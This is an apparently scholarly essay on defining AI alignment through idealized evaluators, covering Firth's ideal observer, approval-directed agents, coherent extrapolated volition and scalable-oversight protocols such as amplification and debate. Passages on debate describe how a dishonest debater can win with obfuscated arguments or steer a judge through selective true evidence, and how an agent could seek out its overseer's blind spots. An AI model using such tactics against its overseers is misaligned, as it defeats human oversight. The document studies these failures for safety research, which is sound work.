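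In a harder case, the observer might care about something nobody would think of. Kawall imagines that its view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He grants that this is possible but sees no reason to believe it, because well-informed and admirable people don't treat such facts as relevant. His example is Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and spent her life among the poor. He thinks the sceptic must explain why more knowledge would have changed her mind about suffering.

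When an agent really can't know the decisive facts, Kawall distinguishes a *right* action from a *justified* one. A doctor who prescribes two drugs whose interaction nobody has discovered does the wrong thing, but is justified and not to blame. Kawall also points out that utilitarians can't foresee all the consequences of an action either, so this problem isn't unique to ideal observer theories.

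These replies work quite well for familiar cases, since nobody needs omniscience to predict that an ideal observer would object to torture. But the comparison with the bat is weaker than it seems, because zoologists can check their predictions by watching bats, while we can check predictions about an ideal observer only against other people's predictions. Kawall answers that knowledge requires only that our judgments be reliable, not that we can prove they are. That may be enough for a person trying to live decently, but a hospital deciding whether to install a system would also want evidence that its judges are reliable.

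Hume's alternative was a less demanding standpoint, the "general point of view", from which one considers how a person's character tends to affect those around them rather than everything it actually causes. Kawall replies that even this requires knowing people's real motives, which they can hide. If we judge by apparent motives instead, the standpoint is easier to reach, but a good liar can fool us. People who judge AI systems face the same tradeoff, since an evaluator who is easier to consult is also easier to deceive.

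### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu accept that no human could be Firth's observer, but think that software could come closer. Their *artificial moral advisor* is a proposed program that gathers the relevant facts, takes a person's moral principles and recommends the option that best fits them. Someone who cares about animal welfare might ask it which restaurant to choose, or someone who cares about the environment which bin to put a cup in. Users who can't state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the advisor would work out rules from the answers.

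| Firth's observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows all non-ethical facts | gathers the facts that the user's principles make relevant |
| Uses all of them at once | processes more information than a person can |
| Disinterested | favours nobody, unless the user tells it to |
| Dispassionate | has no emotions, but can advise on which ones are appropriate |
| Consistent | gives the same advice for the same principles and facts |
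| Otherwise normal | isn't a person, but a normal person uses it |
| The same standard for everyone | a different standard for each user |

The last row shows the largest change. Firth's observer is *absolute*, meaning its verdicts don't refer to what a particular speaker likes or believes. The advisor's verdicts all have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do x". Giubilini and Savulescu prefer this form because it respects people's autonomy, and because a working program needs some test of which facts are relevant. Firth couldn't include such a test without begging the question, but the advisor can take one from its user.

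As a result, the advisor corrects much less than Firth's observer does. It can tell a landlord that a letter misstates the law, but if his only principle is to collect the rent, it won't object to his sending it. To address this problem, Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", basic constraints that a pool of moral experts would help to set. A filter might stop the advisor from ever recommending killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where that would be justified. The filters make the advisor safer, but they bring back the question of who the evaluators should be, since somebody has to pick the experts.

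The advisor also doesn't react to the facts as Firth's observer does. The observer looks at all of them and then approves or disapproves, whereas the advisor calculates what follows from principles it already has. The advisor is more like a well-informed version of its user, as in full-information accounts of a person's good, than an independent judge. Someone still has to rank the user's principles if they conflict.

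Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will make people think again. A user who adopts utilitarianism and is advised to give away half his income may decide to give a third instead, or to abandon utilitarianism. But they concede that a user who checks the advice will be applying the same principles that produced it. If those principles are bad, the advice may still look sound to the user.

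## Informed and reflective evaluators proposed for AI

Nobody can consult Firth's ideal observer, but an AI system might be able to predict what a less idealized evaluator would say. Researchers have proposed, for example, an ordinary person with a few more hours to think, and humanity as a whole after centuries of moral growth.

### A few more hours

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested building agents that do whatever a particular person would rate most highly after thinking it over. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents the idea with a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur only has to predict what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few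 hours to decide, so Hugh doesn't need to rate anything. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once, and the imaginary Hugh can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants or the benefit of hindsight.

The less capable of Arthur and Hugh limits how well Arthur can act. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins a chess game thirty moves later. He won't play it if Hugh would still call it a blunder after several hours of thought, or if Hugh would see the point but Arthur can't tell that he would. To get around this limit, Christiano proposes that Hugh rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next. Hugh could follow each of these decisions, and together they might add up to better chess than he could play himself.

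A well-informed Hugh can also make Arthur reckless. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur crosses no matter how little it gains.

Christiano suggests two corrections and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh could judge actions by what Arthur knew, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or his ratings could reflect how good or bad each outcome is. For example, he might give 0 to a fatal crossing, 1 to a safe crossing or to avoiding a collapse, and 0.995 to stopping at a bridge that would have held. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the expected rating for stopping is now 0.99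 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur stops.

The same problem arises for a definition of alignment if its evaluator knows how everything turns out and can only accept or reject outputs. That evaluator would accept every output of a system that gambled with its passengers' lives and got lucky. Giving the evaluator more information can therefore make the definition worse, unless the evaluator also considers what the system could have known.

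### Approval for approved reasons

Christiano lists three main concerns about approval-directed agents:

1. They may be less useful than agents that pursue goals, unless the overseer is extremely powerful.
2. Examples of approval may not be enough to teach a system what approval is, if it doesn't already share concepts with its programmers.
3. It may be unrealistic to build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed parts inside it.

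He is cautiously optimistic about the first two. He thinks the third is probably the most important, and guesses that the answer depends on how AI develops.

The worry is that a goal-directed part of Arthur might search for whatever gets a high rating. Hugh makes mistakes even after hours of thought, and a thorough search would find the actions he overrates. Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, rather than because it leads to a higher final rating. Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for his own blind spots, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. Hugh may still approve of an action that exploits his errors, but Arthur would not be choosing it "for approved reasons".

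This can't apply to every computation Arthur runs, because Arthur has to run a great deal of code just to work out whether Hugh would approve of something. It also changes what Hugh is evaluating. If two versions of Arthur took the same action, but only one searched for Hugh's blind spots first, Hugh would object only to that one, and a definition based on outputs alone can't distinguish them.

Christiano deliberately keeps Hugh's reflection short because somebody who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions probably wouldn't change Hugh's values much, which also means they probably wouldn't correct them much.

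### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) idealizes the evaluator much further. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, Yudkowsky counts box B as his *volition*, because Fred would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky proposed putting humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* in charge of a superintelligent AI. That volition is roughly what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together.

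| Change | What it corrects | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | factual mistakes | Fred asks for the empty box |
| Thinking faster | clumsy plans | someone uses an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana, when three ropes and a teddy bear would do |
| Being who we wish we were | desires that people disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill |
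| Growing up together | the effects of isolation | a person makes every decision alone in a padded cell |

These changes are the "extrapolated" part. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not given one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. If the distance is long, the person would not understand their own extrapolated wish.

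Wishes are "coherent" when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly disagrees. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the majority wouldn't necessarily prevail. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to read, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

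So the evaluator here is an extrapolated version of everyone, and it gives a verdict only where their extrapolated wishes cohere. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips. They might agree much less about what they do want.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy *indirect normativity*, in which designers say how to find out what is good instead of saying what it is. Christiano considers approval-directed agents closely related but a more realistic start, because Hugh has to judge only the next action, not the whole future of the universe.

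The main argument for the indirect route is that designers are fallible. Yudkowsky points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and that later generations may be just as horrified by something people do today. If programmers gave a powerful AI a short list of moral principles, it would go on enforcing their mistakes. Even the extrapolation procedure is only meant as a first draft, used to find out what people would want to replace it with. But Yudkowsky concedes that different first drafts might lead to different final versions.

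It is also hard to see how anyone could check the result. Fred will agree about the diamond as soon as somebody opens the boxes, but he can't examine a wiser version of himself to see what it would want. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, or believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting. He thinks AI needs different precautions, because humans evolved a tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". That may be a reason to trust a well-designed AI more than a politician, but Fred would still have to accept its account of what he really wants without being able to check it.

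### The good person in developers' documents

Companies that build AI systems currently appeal to more familiar figures. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and compare Claude to "experienced senior professionals", whom people trust to do without a rigid checklist. When they explain why Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight, they argue that respecting it is "what a good person would do if they were in Claude's position". (The web edition, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, still had the same opening text in late November 2026.)

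The good person in this passage acts rather than evaluates, but becomes an evaluator if we ask whether such a person would stand behind Claude's output. The larger difference from Firth's observer is the word "good", which brings back the circularity that Firth avoided. The circularity matters less for practical guidance. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because it learned from human text, so the phrase can point to an idea Claude already has.

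But the system being evaluated also has to imagine its evaluator. If Claude has a distorted idea of a good person, it may follow that idea with complete confidence. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. They therefore want Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning and its other values seem to favour doing so. Under this plan, Claude's idea of a good person guides most of its behaviour, but people keep the power to stop it.

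OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revision's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

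A professional norm is a kind of collective verdict by a profession, and it involves very little idealization. A model that follows pharmacists' norms will check a plan for known drug interactions, which is more than the family doctor did, but it won't find an interaction that the profession has missed. People can look up the norm, though, which they can't do with the wishes of extrapolated humanity.

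### Sixteen minutes of reflection

Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have an AI system predict the outcome of reflection. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people actually reflect. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent in a simple game behaved "respectfully". The agent moved around a grid picking apples, sometimes in orchards that belonged to others. Each participant had a conversation with a language model, which took about 16 minutes on average:

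1. The participant looked at a few varied examples and explained why the agent was or wasn't respectful in each.
2. The model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider.
3. The participant responded and, if their idea of respect had changed, went through the examples again.
4. The model picked the new example it was least sure about, and the participant explained their verdict on it.

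The model's uncertainty was calculated as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities it gave to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Afterwards, the participants labelled 50 scenarios, and the model used the conversation to predict their verdicts. With the two verdicts weighted equally, its accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that got the participant's explanations without the reflective exchange. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and reflection raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 65%. With so few people, that estimate is very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 27 points). Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so newer models might do considerably better with or without reflection.

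In interviews, several participants in the first study said they had changed their definition of respect because of features the model suggested. The conversation may also have helped people express standards they already had. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so the model may have predicted their labels better partly because it had influenced them. Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift while people graded outputs, whereas here the system also proposed new criteria.

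After reflecting, the participants still didn't share a common view of respect. Blair and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the driving dilemmas. Only one pair of participants in the first study used exactly the same features to judge respect. Blair and colleagues didn't measure agreement before the conversations, so reflection may have brought people somewhat closer together or pushed them further apart.

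### Would more reflection produce one verdict?

The participants had only sixteen minutes, and they might have agreed if they had had years. But Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher and one of the constitution's lead authors, doubts that even one person's reflection must lead to a single conclusion. He is sympathetic to the view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value, but thinks it has three problems: indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

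**Indeterminacy.** If a robot has the goal "maximize paperclips" written into its code, engineers can make it smarter and better informed without changing that goal. People have no such fixed goal. Their desires, habits and principles conflict, and idealization has to make them consistent. The result may depend on which books a person reads first or whom they meet. Knowing all the facts doesn't settle how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with an elegant theory. A person who knew everything might also be so alien that nobody could tell whether they had discovered something valuable or gone wrong.

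One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose Nora, who considers herself an altruist, inherits some money, and an AI system draws up a plan for giving half of it to a malaria charity. There are at least two reasonable ways to idealize her:

- *Full exposure*: Nora learns every relevant fact and considers every serious argument and book, including the novel.
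- *Trusted steps*: Nora learns the same facts, but she takes each step only if she approves of it beforehand, knowing how it would change her. She decides not to read the novel.

After full exposure Nora rejects the plan, and after trusted steps she accepts it. The first Nora thinks the second has hidden from an insight. The second thinks the first has been brainwashed by a book. They can agree about the money, about malaria and even about what the novel does to people, so there is no further fact that would settle the matter between them. (What to call the plan if both idealizations are admissible is a separate question.)

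**Circularity.** The actual Nora may be torn between the procedures, and relying on her preference would exempt her current views about reflection from the scrutiny that all her other views undergo. Asking an idealized Nora doesn't help, because somebody first has to decide how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would choose. Each idealized Nora approves of the process that produced her, but her approval does little to recommend it, since successful brainwashing could have the same effect and the steward's user also approved of the steward.

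*Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay proposing a variation on coherent extrapolated volition, tries to separate good reflection from bad. Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it on learning what it was. But people can endorse the wrong things, and a system that looked for whatever they would most readily endorse would probably exploit their mistakes. The essay therefore aims at *legitimacy*, the ideal that endorsement is supposed to track. Reasoning is more legitimate if, for example, it is logically valid, survives attempts to refute it and wasn't produced to reach a particular conclusion. Manipulation and drunkenness make it less legitimate. This standard would exclude many bad procedures, but perhaps neither of Nora's, since the novel contains no bad logic and she has a sensible reason for avoiding it. A reader's comment on the essay objects more generally that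 people have conflicting notions of legitimacy, which can lead them to mutually disagreeable conclusions.

**Passivity.** If the right choice is whatever an idealized Nora would choose, the actual Nora only has to predict it. The idealized Nora can't settle the question by prediction, because she already has all the facts and the answer depends on what she is about to choose. At some point she has to decide without any further standard to consult. Carlsmith thinks that actual people can do this too, and may even reject what their idealized selves would want. AI developers would also have to choose between full exposure and trusted steps, since learning more about Nora wouldn't be enough to show them which is better, and their choice would determine what happens to the money.

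Different idealizations can still agree on some things. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible idealization of an ordinary person would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, and that many different procedures may well converge on more than this. A definition could count only the verdicts that all reasonable idealizations share, much as Firth's formula does with ideal observers, but it would give no verdict on Nora's plan.

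In a reply to Carlsmith, Christiano agrees that "good is what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't really work as a definition, but considers it a useful heuristic. People often make decisions while fending off disasters or fighting each other. They can imagine versions of themselves without those pressures, and might reasonably trust those versions to judge better, including about how to improve themselves further. They would then improve in small steps, with the version at each step approving the next.

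Carlsmith thinks this gradual version is a reasonable one to defer to, but he doesn't claim that its steps are neutral. Even a simple improvement can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires or the balance of power within a group. He expects the heuristic to lose its value fairly soon, once people have fixed the most obvious problems and have to decide which further idealizations are best.

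A hospital could use it without settling any of these disputes, by giving its reviewers a drug interaction database and a free afternoon, then letting them decide how to conduct the next round. The first round would probably catch the warfarin plan. After several rounds, the reviewers might mostly be arguing about how bluntly a chatbot should talk to dying patients, and which side won could depend on how they had chosen to reflect.

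## Evaluators assisted by AI

Researchers on scalable oversight would give the hospital's reviewers much more help than a drug interaction database. They propose that AI systems break an output into parts, answer questions about it or criticize it while a person decides whether to accept it. Under the schema, S is then aligned for E if and only if E, *with this help*, would accept S's outputs.

This evaluator could be built, unlike Firth's observer or humanity's extrapolated volition. Most of its verdicts would stay hypothetical, because nobody will review everything a widely used system writes. But a hospital that is unsure what the assisted doctor would say about a particular plan can have the doctor review it with the assistants.

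### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes one way to build an AI-assisted evaluator, called *amplification*. Amplification starts with a person, H, and an AI assistant, X, which isn't much use at first.

1. H receives a question, splits it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of X, and combines the copies' replies into an answer.
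2. Training adjusts X so that it gives, without help, the answer that H gave with help.
3. H takes on harder questions with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats.

After the first cycle, X imitates H working with poor helpers. After the second, it imitates H working with helpers who each imitate H. If the training worked perfectly and H always asked three smaller questions, X would after ten cycles imitate a hierarchy of 29,524 copies of H. At fifteen minutes each, that is more than 7,000 hours of work, although H never works for longer than fifteen minutes at a time. (Christiano had a similar plan for Hugh, who was to rate small decisions that together add up to better chess than his own.)

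This might help with checking a treatment plan of sixteen drugs, which contains 120 pairs. Pharmacists in the study mentioned earlier caught only 17% of the interactions in a list of that length. An amplified doctor could give each pair to a separate copy of X and wouldn't have to keep the whole list in mind.

But the doctor still decides what to ask. If a danger arises only when three of the drugs are taken together, asking about pairs will not reveal it, and there are 560 possible trios. Also, if each copy has an independent 1% chance of answering wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong answer among the 120 is about 70%, and nobody in this arrangement is assigned to find it.

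### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), an opponent has that job. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a weaker judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer, as long as the debaters can narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

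Suppose a patient has received eight small bags of fluid. Each bag contained either saline, with 354 mg of sodium, or glucose solution, with none. System A states that the patient received 1,416 mg of sodium in total, and system B disputes this. A must split the figure into two parts, and B chooses which part to dispute next.

| Step | A's figures | B disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 708 mg from bags 1–4 and 708 mg from bags 5–8 | bags 5–8 |
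| 2 | 354 mg from bags 5–6 and 354 mg from bags 7–8 | bags 5–6 |
| 3 | 354 mg from bag 5 and none from bag 6 | bag 6 |

The judge reads the label on bag 6, sees that it contained saline, and rules for B. Apart from reading that label, the judge only has to check at each step that A's two figures add up to the previous one. The judge never learns the correct total, which is 1,770 mg. A million bags would take only twenty steps.

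Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The disagreement narrows to one step, then to what a library does, and finally to which version of the library is installed. A human judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

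Irving and his coauthors proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge who works in *polynomial time* can settle any question in *PSPACE*. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the judge needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. Checking every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but two perfect players would show the judge a single line, and the judge would only have to see who won.

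Optimal play is a strong assumption. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that B must be able to tell which of A's claims are false, which can be much harder than it was for A to make them. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters can solve any problem in PSPACE. An evaluator with such debaters is about as hypothetical as Firth's observer, whereas one that a hospital could build would have debaters that sometimes miss the flaw. Anyone who defines alignment by "what E would accept after a debate" has to say whether E's debaters are perfect or fallible.

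### Flaws that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this gap. In the *obfuscated-arguments problem*, the debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that both sides know the argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Let N be the product of two very large primes, and suppose that a debater, Alice, claims that N is prime. Both debaters can quickly test this and see that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To find it, her opponent, Bob, would have to make progress on factoring N, and no known method is fast enough, so he can only guess. After three rounds of this, the chance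 that he has picked the false claim every time is 1 in 1,000, so Alice nearly always wins with a claim that both of them know is false. Barnes found that such arguments also arose unplanned in experiments.

One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any step, but that gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that most of the argument can stay unwritten. *Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what Bob has to do:

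1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses one of these claims to pursue and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for the human judge to decide.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous probability in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

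Bob no longer has to find the false claim about N. He can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely, which gives each of Alice's claims a probability of 90%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one. Her claim about that range is true, and Bob's estimate is ten percentage points too low. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by at most one point. Her gains depend on the size of his errors, so they stay small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities whose errors Alice can't exploit much on average over many questions, and that he can do so without using vastly more computation than she does.

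### Sturdy and fragile arguments

The cost falls on Alice when she is right. Bob can express a little doubt about each of her claims, and in some arguments a little doubt about everything is enough to sink the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This has to hold even if the errors tend to occur together. (The original version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.)

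The table applies the definition to four arguments. Their example of drug studies suggested the first argument, and Li and colleagues use the second argument's figures for a similar case.

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, because 66 do | about 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, because 50 do | 50 |
| A plan is safe, because none of its 120 pairs of drugs interact | 120 |
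| A plan is dangerous, because this pair interacts | 1 |

To reverse the majority in the first row, 17 of the 66 supporting studies would have to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong. In the second row, one bad study out of 50 is enough to overturn the conclusion.

The last two rows matter most for a definition of alignment. Accepting an output often means accepting that nothing in it is seriously wrong. An argument for that tends to be fragile because a single failure anywhere refutes it, while an argument for rejection needs only one good example. Alice can look for overlapping evidence. In the software case, she could supply many tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. If she can't find a stable argument, she loses the debate even when both debaters know that she is right. Brown-Cohen and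 colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That is sensible when training a system, but a definition built on the protocol would count some good outputs as unacceptable because nobody could produce a stable enough argument for them. For the mathematical parts of an argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs instead.

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob works out ρ from the structure of the argument, and if it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if her conclusion is false. With the 66 studies, he picks one at random. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least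 17 of the 66 don't support the drug, so he has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one. Bob can do this without knowing which studies are bad, as long as he understands how the argument fits together.

After d levels of this, a lie has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching the judge. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and 300 independent debates would have about a 99% chance of exposing the lie. If Alice broke each claim into 99 smaller ones, there would be 970,299 claims to check at the bottom level.

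This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee covers each question, whereas the older protocol's guarantee holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in the older protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's, which makes training harder. But Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. Any method that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions needs at least roughly ρ^d questions, so fragile arguments will still require many human answers.

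All of these theorems assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. If the judge misreads the label on bag 6, A wins with the wrong total. That may not matter much with labels, which people can read twice, but it matters more if the judge has a consistent bias, because the same bias will be present even if the debate is repeated 300 times.

### Choosing among true statements

A judge with no such bias can also reach the right verdict but be led to suspect something the debate was not about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins honestly. But from the many true things that could be said about the bridge, the debater selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

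Their mathematical version uses an earlier protocol in which one debater estimates the probability of each step of a long calculation and a cross-examiner challenges estimates that look wrong. The debater adds a small amount to every estimate if some hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts it if the hypothesis is false. Holland and colleagues prove that this hardly affects who wins if the shift is less than an eighth of the discrepancy that triggers a challenge. But the transcript contains more information about the hypothesis as the number of steps grows. Similarly, a shift of one percentage point in a fair coin can't be detected from a single toss, but over 10,000 tosses it produces about 5,100 heads instead of 5,000, a difference that chance alone rarely causes.

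The theorems measure what the transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis. They don't show that a judge would notice the hint or believe it, though Holland and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which language models manipulated beliefs without saying anything directly false. The judge did get the safety question right, as a defender of debate might point out, but it may next have to decide who pays for the repairs. The arguments that help E with one verdict can influence its later ones, much as the steward's advice changed what its user wanted.

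Holland and colleagues suggest letting the cross-examiner average the errors over many steps, which exposes a consistent bias too small to challenge in any single step. In their model, a debater with a large enough bias then wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. The judge has to do more checking, and the test detects only this kind of persistent numerical bias. It would probably not catch the debater at the bridge, whose individual statements are all accurate.

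### How much assistance helps in practice

Debate has done well in experiments where the final disagreement is about something the judge can check. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models with access to a story argue for two different answers to a question about it. A judge who hadn't read the story then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the answers. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so the judge had some evidence that didn't depend on trusting the debaters.

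AI safety research often has no such label. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were consistent with guessing.

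Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is not very reliable.

The researchers also often disagreed among themselves. Before the discussions, two researchers who hadn't talked to each other preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. In the data Baig and colleagues give in the full paper, agreement between researchers from different pairs was 49% after discussion. It rose to 68% only for judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, and to 77% when they also left out the close calls. The 77% therefore describes the cases on which experts are most likely to agree.

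A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models reasoned briefly and couldn't search the web. This seems fair, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved their scores by 17 points. A model that disagrees with the researchers isn't necessarily wrong, since the benchmark measures agreement with ten people with six months to four years of experience.

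Models do much better at research when their success is measured by something other than a person's opinion. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed experiments for eight problems in AI development, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in a small model, and public benchmarks measured how well they did. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

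Together, these results suggest that assistants can already help an evaluator a lot with questions that come down to facts and measurements. They give little reason to expect much help with deciding which of two research plans is more worthwhile. This is unfortunate for the definition, because E could often have looked up the facts anyway, given enough time.

### The judgments left at the end

Breaking a question into smaller ones can still leave questions that require judgment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of agents is safe. Somebody has to combine the findings into an overall assessment. One of the smaller questions might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new and different system. Experts disagree about such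 judgments, yet the existing protocols assume that one person can answer every small question clearly and correctly.

The treatment plan has the same problem. Two debaters can establish that adding fluconazole to warfarin raises the patient's risk of bleeding, and by how much. If they then disagree about whether curing the infection is worth that risk, looking up more facts won't settle it. The judge has to decide, and a patient acting as judge might decide differently from a pharmacologist who heard the same debate.

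Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that current protocols can recombine the answers. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is almost zero, but if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. The corrected stability condition allows for correlated errors, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. With ρ = 4 and a 10% chance of error in each claim, the conclusion could be wrong up to 40% of the time.

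They still think breaking up a question helps, as long as people judge the smaller questions more reliably than the original one. They leave open how often that holds for research of this kind.

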